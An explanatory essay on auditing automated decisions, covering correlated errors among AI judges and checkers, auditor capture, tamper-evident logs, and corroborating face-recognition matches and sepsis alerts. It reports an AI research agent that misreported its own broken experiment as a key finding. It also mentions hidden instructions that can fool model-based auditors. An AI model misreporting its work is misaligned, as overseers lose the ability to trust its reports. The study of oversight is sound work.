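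They acknowledge that each scale only ranks its own levels, so a 2 for control may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. Splitting one level of a scale into two would change some audits' overall grades even though the audits themselves were the same. In their own calculations, an audit graded 1 for control, 2 for components and 3 for evidence gets a 1 overall because of who controls it, yet it misses more faults because of shared components. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades and treat the lowest as a summary.

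### Records that nobody can secretly change

The evidence grades depend on three techniques.

A *signed log* attaches a digital signature to each record. The signature is a code calculated from the record and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes a loan amount from $12,000 to $21,000, the check fails. But if the bank holds the secret key, it can change the record and sign it again.

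To prevent this, the bank's system regularly condenses the entire log into a short fingerprint and sends it to *outside witnesses*, who keep copies. The fingerprint works like the commitment the bank published for its model. If the bank later alters or deletes an old record, the log will no longer match the witnesses' copies. However, the bank could still write a false record in the first place.

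*Attested execution* makes that harder. The decision program runs in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't alter. The processor fingerprints the loaded program and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. An auditor compares this fingerprint with that of the approved program. The key that signs the decision records exists only inside the sealed area, so a valid signature shows that the approved program generated the record.

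Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it decided correctly. It also relies on the chip being secure, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from the sealed areas of such chips.

A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe measurements by Certisyn, a company that keeps fingerprints of public web pages. Of 3,413 addresses, it excluded 82 because its software may have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped at its maximum of 8,388,608 bytes. A fingerprint of half a page can still have a valid signature and a dozen witnesses. Similarly, a bank could keep a tamper-proof log that covers online applications but omits those made in branches. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it leaves out.

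### The cost of correlated error

Correlated error is the tendency of two checkers to miss the same faults because they share components, data or blind spots. If each checker's overall error rate stays the same, a stronger correlation means the second catches fewer of the faults the first missed.

Suppose a decision system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. When both miss rates are equal,

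*r* = (P(both miss) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 10% of faults and the misses are unrelated, both miss 1%. If *r* is 0.44, both miss 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.0496, or about 5%. The table shows what this means for 1,000 faults, of which the system misses 100:

| Correlation | Both miss | Faults the auditor catches, out of the 100 the system missed |
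| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.44 | 5.0% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 |

In every row, the auditor catches 90% of all faults. A bank could therefore truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate for an auditor that finds almost nothing the bank's own system missed. A more useful figure is the share of the system's mistakes that the auditor catches.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

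The 0.44 comes from research on language models that grade text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

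The average of *n* independent opinions has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded 2.18 down to 2 and worked backwards to get a correlation of 0.44. Kohli did measure 0.44 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Replacing 0.44 with 0.391 lowers the share of faults that both checkers miss only from 5.0% to 4.5%.

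The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. An auditor who reports that nine AI reviewers unanimously approved a decision is therefore offering much weaker evidence than the unanimity suggests.

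Using models from different companies barely lowered the correlation, which was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, so human reviewers make correlated errors too, though fewer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

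### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers encountered correlated error decades earlier. N-version programming, in which several programmers independently write the same program and the versions vote on each answer, was first proposed in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Interest has revived because AI has made extra versions cheap to write.

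In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers then ran every version on a million random cases.

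The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Similarly, two teams writing income checks for a bank could both forget that some applicants get paid every four weeks instead of monthly.

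The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it. The pair had originally concluded only that multiple versions may still improve reliability, but by less than if they failed independently.

### Whether more checkers help

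How much an extra auditor adds depends on why auditors make the same errors. Some faults may fool every auditor of a certain type, such as a hidden instruction that works on a whole family of models. Or faults may range from easy to hard to catch, in which case each new auditor has some chance of catching even the hard ones.

Ghanem and Al-Bander show that both explanations fit a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, so data on pairs of checkers can't distinguish them. Under the first explanation, 4.6% of faults get past all nine checkers in a group of nine; under the second, 0.9% do. Researchers would need to test groups of at least three auditors to find out which explanation is closer to the truth. Until they do, a provider with money for one more check should probably spend it on a different type of checker, such as a person or a simple program that recalculates the applicant's income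 from bank statements.

### Models judging their own work

An AI auditor may also be too generous to its own model's work. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, favoured text that it would have written itself. This matters because even the strongest models make mistakes. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard.

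*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A second copy of GPT-6 Astra might well accept that interpretation, while a reviewer with different habits would be more likely to ask about the limit. These were research tasks, so they don't show how often such mistakes would happen in an audit.

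### Modelled detection rates

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often various audits would catch faults that an AI purchasing system had missed. The system matches invoices against orders and deliveries. The detection rate is a product of three numbers, one for each property:

detection rate = chance of reporting a fault once found × chance of finding it × (1 if the records could reveal it, otherwise 0)

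The calculation assumes that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm paid by the provider reports 90%, and a regulator's appointee reports all of them. An auditor with the same model and tools as the system finds 9.9% of the faults that the system missed, while one that shares no learned components with it finds 85.9%. An internal team using the first kind of auditor would therefore report 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the missed faults. An outside firm using the second kind would report 0.9 × 85.9% = 77.3%, or 90% for faults that an exact check always finds.

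| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% |
| External firm, different vendor's model, witnessed logs | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90% |
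| Internal team, no shared components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% |
| External firm, no shared components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% |
| Regulator's appointee, no shared components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% |

These rates are calculated from assumed parameters, not measured in any real audit. The 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible assumptions. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the errors of the auditor's model and the system are as correlated as those in Kohli's panel. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything the human audit team would find, so it is weak evidence of how well a competent internal audit department performs.

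Kohli's data suggests one of the assumptions is too pessimistic. The assumed values imply a correlation of about 0.68 for an auditor that uses another version of the system's model, but Kohli measured about 0.44 for different models from the same company. Shared tools and filters could account for some of the difference, but changing vendors may help less than the table implies.

The comparison between the second and fourth rows is more robust. An internal team with different components catches far more hidden instructions than an external firm that runs the provider's own model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the ranking would reverse only if the internal team reported less than about 10% of what it found. A bank may therefore improve its audit more by changing its auditor's software and data than by hiring an outside firm to repeat the same checks.

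### Capture and false comfort

It may be optimistic to assume that a paid outside firm reports 90% of what it finds. If the bank pays an audit firm $200,000 a year and usually renews for five years, the firm risks $1 million by writing a harsh report. An auditor is captured when it starts to serve the party it is supposed to check.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that some people call an audit "third party" even when the audited company hired the auditor. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consulting company ORCAA. HireVue controlled publication, which led to conflicting accounts of the audit. A company's own employees can face stronger pressure than hired auditors. Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products.

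Audit-washing is the use of an audit to make a system look better than the findings justify. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Clearview faced legal action in several places over how it had collected photos of people's faces, and accuracy was not the main complaint against it. A bank could similarly commission a study showing that its software treats men and women alike, then cite it when customers complain that the bank's letters give false reasons for its decisions.

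An auditor with no conflict of interest can still give false assurance if it fails to test for an important problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which did not depend on vendors for its income, regularly tested facial recognition software but didn't compare error rates between demographic groups until 2019. When it did, it found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

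Passing a weak audit barely changes the odds that a system is sound. Suppose one in five lenders has a serious fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor catches 5.9% of such faults, a clean report lowers the chance that the lender has one from 20% to 19%. If the auditor catches 77.3%, the chance falls to about 5%. The two reports could be worded identically, so a customer or regulator needs to know how the auditor reached its conclusion.

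### Remedies for capture

Raji and colleagues argue that evidence from other regulated fields favours choosing and paying auditors independently, giving them access to systems, setting clear standards, and publishing the results.

*Accredited auditors* who sign misleading reports to keep a client risk losing their licence. The accreditation body can also test whether auditors are competent. But journalists, academics and campaign groups have uncovered many of the worst cases of algorithmic harm, and few of them would apply for a licence. Accreditation should therefore determine who can carry out a legally required audit, without restricting who may investigate.

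*Pooled funding* removes the financial reason to be lenient. Every lender pays into a fund, and the fund pays auditors a fixed fee whatever they find. But a fixed fee also rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible, so the fund would need to pay someone else to repeat a sample of audits. If lenders also ran the fund, they could collectively favour lenient auditors.

If a regulator assigns the auditor, a bank can't shop around for a lenient one. The regulator could pick an accredited firm at random and replace it every few years, but each new firm would have to learn the bank's system from scratch. Choosing only among firms with lending experience would help, though in a small market that might leave two or three candidates who all know the bank well.

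A *right to publish* prevents a provider from suppressing a report. The auditor could give the provider a few weeks to correct mistakes in the report and identify real trade secrets, then publish it with the provider's reply. Auditors may also need legal protection, because a provider that can't block a report could still sue over it. Providers will object that a mistaken report could do lasting damage before anyone corrects it, which is a fair reason for the delay and the reply but would not justify letting them block publication.

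Assigned auditors and pooled funding look like the most important pair, because the provider would no longer choose or pay the auditor. With enforceable access, they would raise the control grade from 2 to 3, but they wouldn't improve the other two grades.

### Who audits the auditor

Etzioni and Etzioni had no new answer to who guards their AI Guardians. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their three grades to the auditor too, asking who controls it, whether it shares components with the systems that produced the records, and whether anyone could have altered its logs. A model that audits invoices drafted by its own model family gets a 0. But someone has to assign these grades. Certisyn gave itself a 2 for control, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that this claim rates a 0 for control because the company was grading its own work.

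The chain of auditors checking other auditors can stop at a check that anyone can repeat. If an auditor reports that the bank's published scorecard gives the woman 95 points, anyone with the scorecard and her details can add up the points, so nobody needs to trust the auditor or appoint a second one. The same is true of checking a signature or comparing a log with the fingerprint that witnesses hold. Auditors should therefore do as much of their work as possible in steps like these and publish the steps.

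Judgements that can't be reduced to a calculation need a different test. A regulator can plant known faults in the files, such as 50 doctored applications, and count how many the auditor finds. It should include sound applications too, because an auditor that flags everything will find every fault. Certisyn tested its own software this way, and the software raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases. That result is encouraging, but with only 60 cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. The test also measures only how well an auditor finds the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

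Other stopping points still require trust, but in someone with less at stake. Attested execution requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, which has little interest in whether one bank's refusals look lawful. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person, never an AI system, to sign the auditor's opinion, and that person must have the authority to withhold it. The signer can be wrong or corrupt, but a court can question them and a professional body can discipline them.

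Repeating an auditor's checks can't show whether the auditor chose the right ones. If the people who wrote the checks misunderstood the lending rules in the same way as the people who configured the bank's software, everyone who reran the checks would get the same wrong answer. The auditor can make such mistakes easier to find by publishing the questions it asked and the ones it left out, so that journalists, refused applicants and their lawyers can propose others.

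## Corroborating the decision with separate evidence

Even an auditor that shares no software with the bank would uphold the bank's decision to refuse the woman if the auditor relied on the merged credit file. The other creditor's ledger is more useful because a mix-up at the credit bureau doesn't change what that creditor wrote down.

### What counts as corroboration

Evidence corroborates a decision if it meets two conditions. It must be likelier to turn up when the decision is right than when it is wrong, and its errors must not depend on the system's errors. Bayes' rule gives the value of such evidence:

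odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | decision right) / P(evidence | decision wrong)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 4 to 1 that a decision is right mean an 80% chance.

A second credit bureau's report of late payments is weaker evidence if both bureaus could have made the same mistake. Suppose the second bureau reports late payments for 80% of people who paid late and 2% of people who never did. If its mistakes were independent of the first bureau's, its report would be 40 times as likely if this woman had paid late as if she hadn't. But if the first bureau was wrong about her, it probably confused her with a stranger who has a similar name, and the second bureau may have done the same. If the second bureau repeats the mistake in 40% of such cases, the ratio is 80/40, or only 2.

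So the denominator has to describe cases the system has already got wrong. Evidence is fully independent if it is wrong as often in those cases as in any others. Partly dependent evidence can still be useful, but it is less useful than it appears.

### A face search with ten false matches

Police face searches show why a decision may need corroboration even when the software rarely makes mistakes. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, and the software searches a database for similar faces.

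Suppose the database holds one million photographs and the software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 of them, so a search produces about 10 false matches. Suppose also a 90% chance that the culprit is in the database and the software finds him. On average, a search then returns 0.9 correct matches and 10 false ones, so the chance that a given match is correct is 0.9/10.9, or about 8%.

A match from the database is probably wrong, despite the software's error rate of 1 in 100,000. A match is 90,000 times likelier for the culprit than for an innocent person (0.9/0.00001), but each person in the database starts with odds of only about one in a million of being the culprit. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude from the error rate that a match is almost certainly right. If police searched photographs of the 1,000 employees who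 had a key to the shop, the same software would produce 0.01 false matches on average, and a match would be right about 99% of the time.

The 8% applies to a match chosen at random from the results. The top-ranked match should be right more often, since a culprit's own photograph will usually score higher than a stranger's. But if the culprit isn't in the database, even the top-ranked match is wrong. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who says police wrongly arrested him, points out that a 93% similarity score doesn't mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person.

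Suppose phone records place the matched man near the shop at the time of the theft. If the chance of finding such a record is 80% for the thief and 0.8% for an innocent match, the ratio is 100. The record then raises the odds that the match is right from 0.09 to 9, or a 90% chance. That may be enough to justify further investigation, but one such man in ten would still be innocent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to 99.9%.

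These results assume a 90% chance that the culprit is in the database and the software finds him. If the chance is 45%, a match is right 4% of the time, and the phone record raises this only to 82%.

### Why a witness may only repeat the match

Police often test a facial recognition match by showing a witness the matched person's photograph among several "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. The witness's choice is not fully separate evidence, even though the witness has never used the software. The software chose the matched person for resembling the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit well has a reason to pick the matched person even if he is innocent.

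*Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera* (Kovera, 2023) describes an experiment that helps to show the size of the problem. In this 2008 study by Megreya and Burton, participants saw a live person for 30 seconds and then looked for him among ten photographs. When his photograph was included, 70% picked it, and when it was not, 20.5% picked somebody else's.

If the mistaken picks are spread evenly, each innocent person is picked about 2% of the time, and the ratio is 34. If they all go to the one person who resembles the culprit, the ratio falls to 3.4. The table applies these ratios to the face search. Its fourth row uses the same study's results for people who could see the live person and the photographs together.

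| Evidence added to the match | Chance if the match is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio | Match is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 8% |
| Witness picks him from memory, mistakes spread evenly | 70% | 2.05% | 34 | 75% |
| Witness picks him from memory, all mistakes fall on him | 70% | 20.5% | 3.4 | 24% |
| Someone picks him by comparing faces directly, all mistakes fall on him | 66.9% | 37.8% | 1.8 | 14% |
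| Independent phone record | 80% | 0.8% | 100 | 90% |

The third and fourth rows may still be too favourable, because the experiment did not use the closest lookalike from a search of a million faces. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes police searches of databases holding from tens of millions to over 70 billion images. If witnesses would pick a lookalike as often as they would pick the culprit, the ratio is 1 and the line-up adds no evidence about whether the suspect is the culprit.

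The same witness could corroborate a different lead. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares face searches with fingerprints. Someone wrongly matched by a fingerprint needn't look like the culprit, so a witness who picks that person out provides new information. Whether evidence is independent therefore depends on the lead it is used to corroborate.

### Arrests that followed a match

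In October 2018, someone stole about $3,800 of goods from a Shinola store in Detroit. Michigan State Police compared a still from the store's video with a database that included driving-licence photographs, and the software matched it to Robert Williams. According to Kovera, who wrote her report for Williams's lawsuit, a detective then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft but had watched the video. The contractor kept a still from the video in front of her during the line-up, knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and picked Williams after seven minutes.

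Her situation resembled the fourth row of the table, except that she was working from a dark image of a man in a hat instead of a live person. She compared the same two faces as the software, so her pick was hardly separate evidence. Kovera notes that no other specific evidence linked Williams to the theft. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

Software flagged Robert Dillon, a client of the ACLU of Florida, as a possible match for a man who tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. According to the complaint, the suspect was said to be a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A licence-plate database also showed no sign of his vehicles in the area on the surrounding days. The officer allegedly left these facts out of his warrant application, which relied on the match and on a line-up shown to someone who hadn't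 seen the crime.

The plate records could have helped because their errors don't depend on what Dillon looks like. They couldn't prove his innocence, since plate readers miss cars and a culprit can borrow one. But corroboration requires looking for evidence that could contradict the match and taking it seriously when it does, because an officer who collects only supporting evidence will eventually find some against almost anybody.

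The ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the US after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up, which the ACLU argues "merely repeats" the match. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after a match in a North Dakota case. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million. According to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it.

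We can't calculate an error rate from fifteen arrests. On its own, the Florida database used in Dillon's case handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and nobody has published how many lead to arrests. The count also misses people whose cases never became public. The searches can be useful, and Fitzgerald describes one that helped to convict a man of child sexual abuse material offences. The cases support the narrower conclusion that police have repeatedly treated a resemblance as an identification and then used a second judgement of resemblance to confirm it.

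### Rules for police

Telling officers that a match is only a lead doesn't seem to be enough. Jacksonville Beach's police had such a rule, but the complaint alleges that it didn't specify what evidence officers needed before seeking a warrant. According to a complaint in Reno, reported by Biometric Update, an officer testified that an arrest based on a match required corroboration and that he had none.

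Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams is more specific. White (2024) reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Before holding a line-up, they also need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

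Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever evidence comes first, but the order matters in practice because officers may stop looking if a witness picks the matched man straight away. If they must first find something like the phone record, most innocent people who are matched will never reach a line-up. In the example, the phone record followed by the weaker witness identification brings the chance that the match is right to 97%, compared with 24% for the witness identification alone.

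This rule will sometimes delay an arrest, and police may never find separate evidence against a real thief. Both drawbacks matter more when a suspect is dangerous. But police can still use the match to decide where to look, and without the rule, about three in four of the people arrested in the example would be innocent.

Indiana also bars arrests based only on a match and a line-up, according to the ACLU of Florida. Fitzgerald cites draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an expert body, that investigators should not rely solely on an eyewitness to corroborate a match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the US constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay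 Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud, but hasn't decided whether the detective acted as Osorio alleges.

An Ohio trial judge suppressed evidence after a detective allegedly concealed that an "identification" came from face recognition. An appeals court reversed the order in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act treats biometric identification as high-risk, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Article 14(5), as adopted in 2024, bars organisations from acting on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers systems that pick a person out of many, but not those that only confirm a claimed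 identity, as when someone unlocks a phone.

Under a broad exception, the two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers that requirement disproportionate. These are the uses in which a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. The Act's preamble also allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

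Two reviewers could still catch many false matches. Fitzgerald cites a 2018 study by Heyer and others in which professional reviewers' error rates ranged from 10% for those with the heaviest daily caseloads to 24% for those with the lightest. Suppose each reviewer errs 20% of the time on both true and false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.4 of the original 10 false matches pass both reviews, along with 0.58 of the 0.9 correct ones, so a match that passes both is correct 59% of the time. If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, that falls to 26%.

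Both would improve on 8%, but neither justifies an arrest. The estimate may also be optimistic, because false matches from a large database are harder to reject than ordinary pairs of strangers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that whether reviewers notice a false match depends partly on the algorithm and its security settings. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes Detroit's police department as saying that three people must independently sign off a match before investigators use it. Two or three people who study the same pair of pictures can check the software's comparison, but they add no evidence of where the person was.

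A separate provision of the Act comes closer to requiring corroboration. It bars police from relying solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage when they make decisions with adverse legal effects.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

For some decisions, the separate evidence is what happens later. If a system warns that a patient will develop an illness, the hospital can later check whether the patient did. This evidence usually comes too late to correct the individual decision, but it can help the hospital judge how far to trust future ones.

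The best-known case concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, sold a model that predicted sepsis from patients' records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified 2,552 cases of sepsis using standard clinical criteria.

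At the alert threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model could have helped most with sepsis patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, but it flagged only 183 of them.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic objected that the study hadn't allowed for the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on. Moving the alert threshold could trade missed cases against false alarms, but it couldn't change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

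Timing explains much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, another Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), measured an AUC of 0.87 using the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only the period before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly 0.5 when they used only the period before doctors showed signs of suspecting it. The model seems to have learned partly from tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they were already worried. An alert that follows a doctor's suspicion doesn't corroborate it, much as a witness's pick doesn't corroborate the face match.

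These results apply to the model's first version. Casey Ross reported in *STAT* in 2022 that Epic had overhauled it, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A poor AUC at one hospital also doesn't prove that alerts are useless. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland emergency department, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff saw the first version's alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when they didn't (Tarabichi et al., 2022, *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*). A hospital needs evidence on whether the predictions are accurate, which the Michigan studies tested, and on whether using them changes care, which the Cleveland trial tested. It needs new evidence on both when the model changes.

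Outcomes can mislead auditors if the system influences them. If an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the useful warning will look like a false alarm in the hospital's records. The opposite happens if a doctor diagnoses sepsis in a borderline case because the software flagged it. Whoever records the outcome should therefore not know what the system predicted, and the audit must include some patients whose doctors saw no alert, for comparison.

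### Human reviewers who defer

Providers often say that a person reviews each high-impact decision. That review corroborates the decision if the reviewer reaches the same conclusion independently, but it adds very little if the reviewer mostly accepts the system's recommendation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects evidence on how wrong AI advice affects human decisions. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong treatment recommendations did the most harm when they came with limited but easily understood explanations.

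The EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because flawless officers would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time. As with auditors, the share of the system's mistakes that officers catch is a more useful measure. An organisation can estimate it by planting mistakes, as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert.

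A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is closer to the bank's situation. Some of its 1,400 professionals received hiring and lending recommendations from AI systems, one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So reviewers can have their own biases, apart from trusting the machine too much.

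Suppose 80% of the bank's refusals are right. A deferential reviewer upholds 97% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, so her agreement has a ratio of 1.08 and raises the chance that a refusal is right from 80% to only 81%. A second reviewer decides before seeing the software's answer, and reaches the same conclusion in 85% of the right refusals and 15% of the wrong ones. She disagrees with the software more often and is wrong in 15% of cases, but her agreement has a ratio of 5.7 and raises the chance to 96%.

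### Making a second opinion separate

The easiest way to get an independent judgment from a reviewer is to have her record her own decision before she sees the software's recommendation. The EDPS describes this arrangement in radiology. It also distinguishes sequential from parallel review by a second person. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's answer and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, neither knows what the other decided, as when two readers assess a breast scan separately. Parallel review avoids anchoring the second person to the first answer, though sequential review may be better at explaining a mistake once somebody suspects one.

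Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer won't help if both read the same wrong facts. Anyone who assessed the woman's application from the merged credit file would refuse her, even without seeing the first decision. The second reviewer needs a separate file, or at least permission to gather more evidence, such as by checking the creditor's ledger or phoning the applicant. The call could be the most valuable part of the review, because the applicant knows which debts aren't hers.

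The reviewer must also be able to overturn the result without being penalized for it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the software, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff were supposed to validate the notices, but managers set volume targets and many staff processed notices without proper review.

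Separate reviews use up much of the time that automation saves. If a loan officer needs 40 minutes to assess an application from scratch and 3 minutes to approve the software's answer, reviewing 1,000 refusals separately takes 667 hours instead of 50. A bank could reasonably object to doing this for every small loan, but three-minute approvals don't amount to a second opinion. The bank would learn more by spending the same 50 hours on full reviews of 75 randomly chosen refusals.

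When the software and the loan officer disagree, it is better to find a fact that would settle the question, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. The software may well be more accurate than the loan officer, so automatically preferring her decision could make matters worse.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Some decisions make it impossible to observe the outcome that would show whether they were correct. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which classified people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. If a court used a similar forecast to keep a man in custody, nobody would learn whether he would have committed a burglary if released.

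Releasing a defendant doesn't show whether a 30% forecast that he will reoffend was right, because the forecast is compatible with either outcome. Outcomes can show at most whether about 300 of every 1,000 people with that forecast reoffend, and courts see this only for the people they release. Suppose strict judges release 600 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 60 of those reoffend. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 400 in custody would have reoffended, to 46%, if all of them would have.

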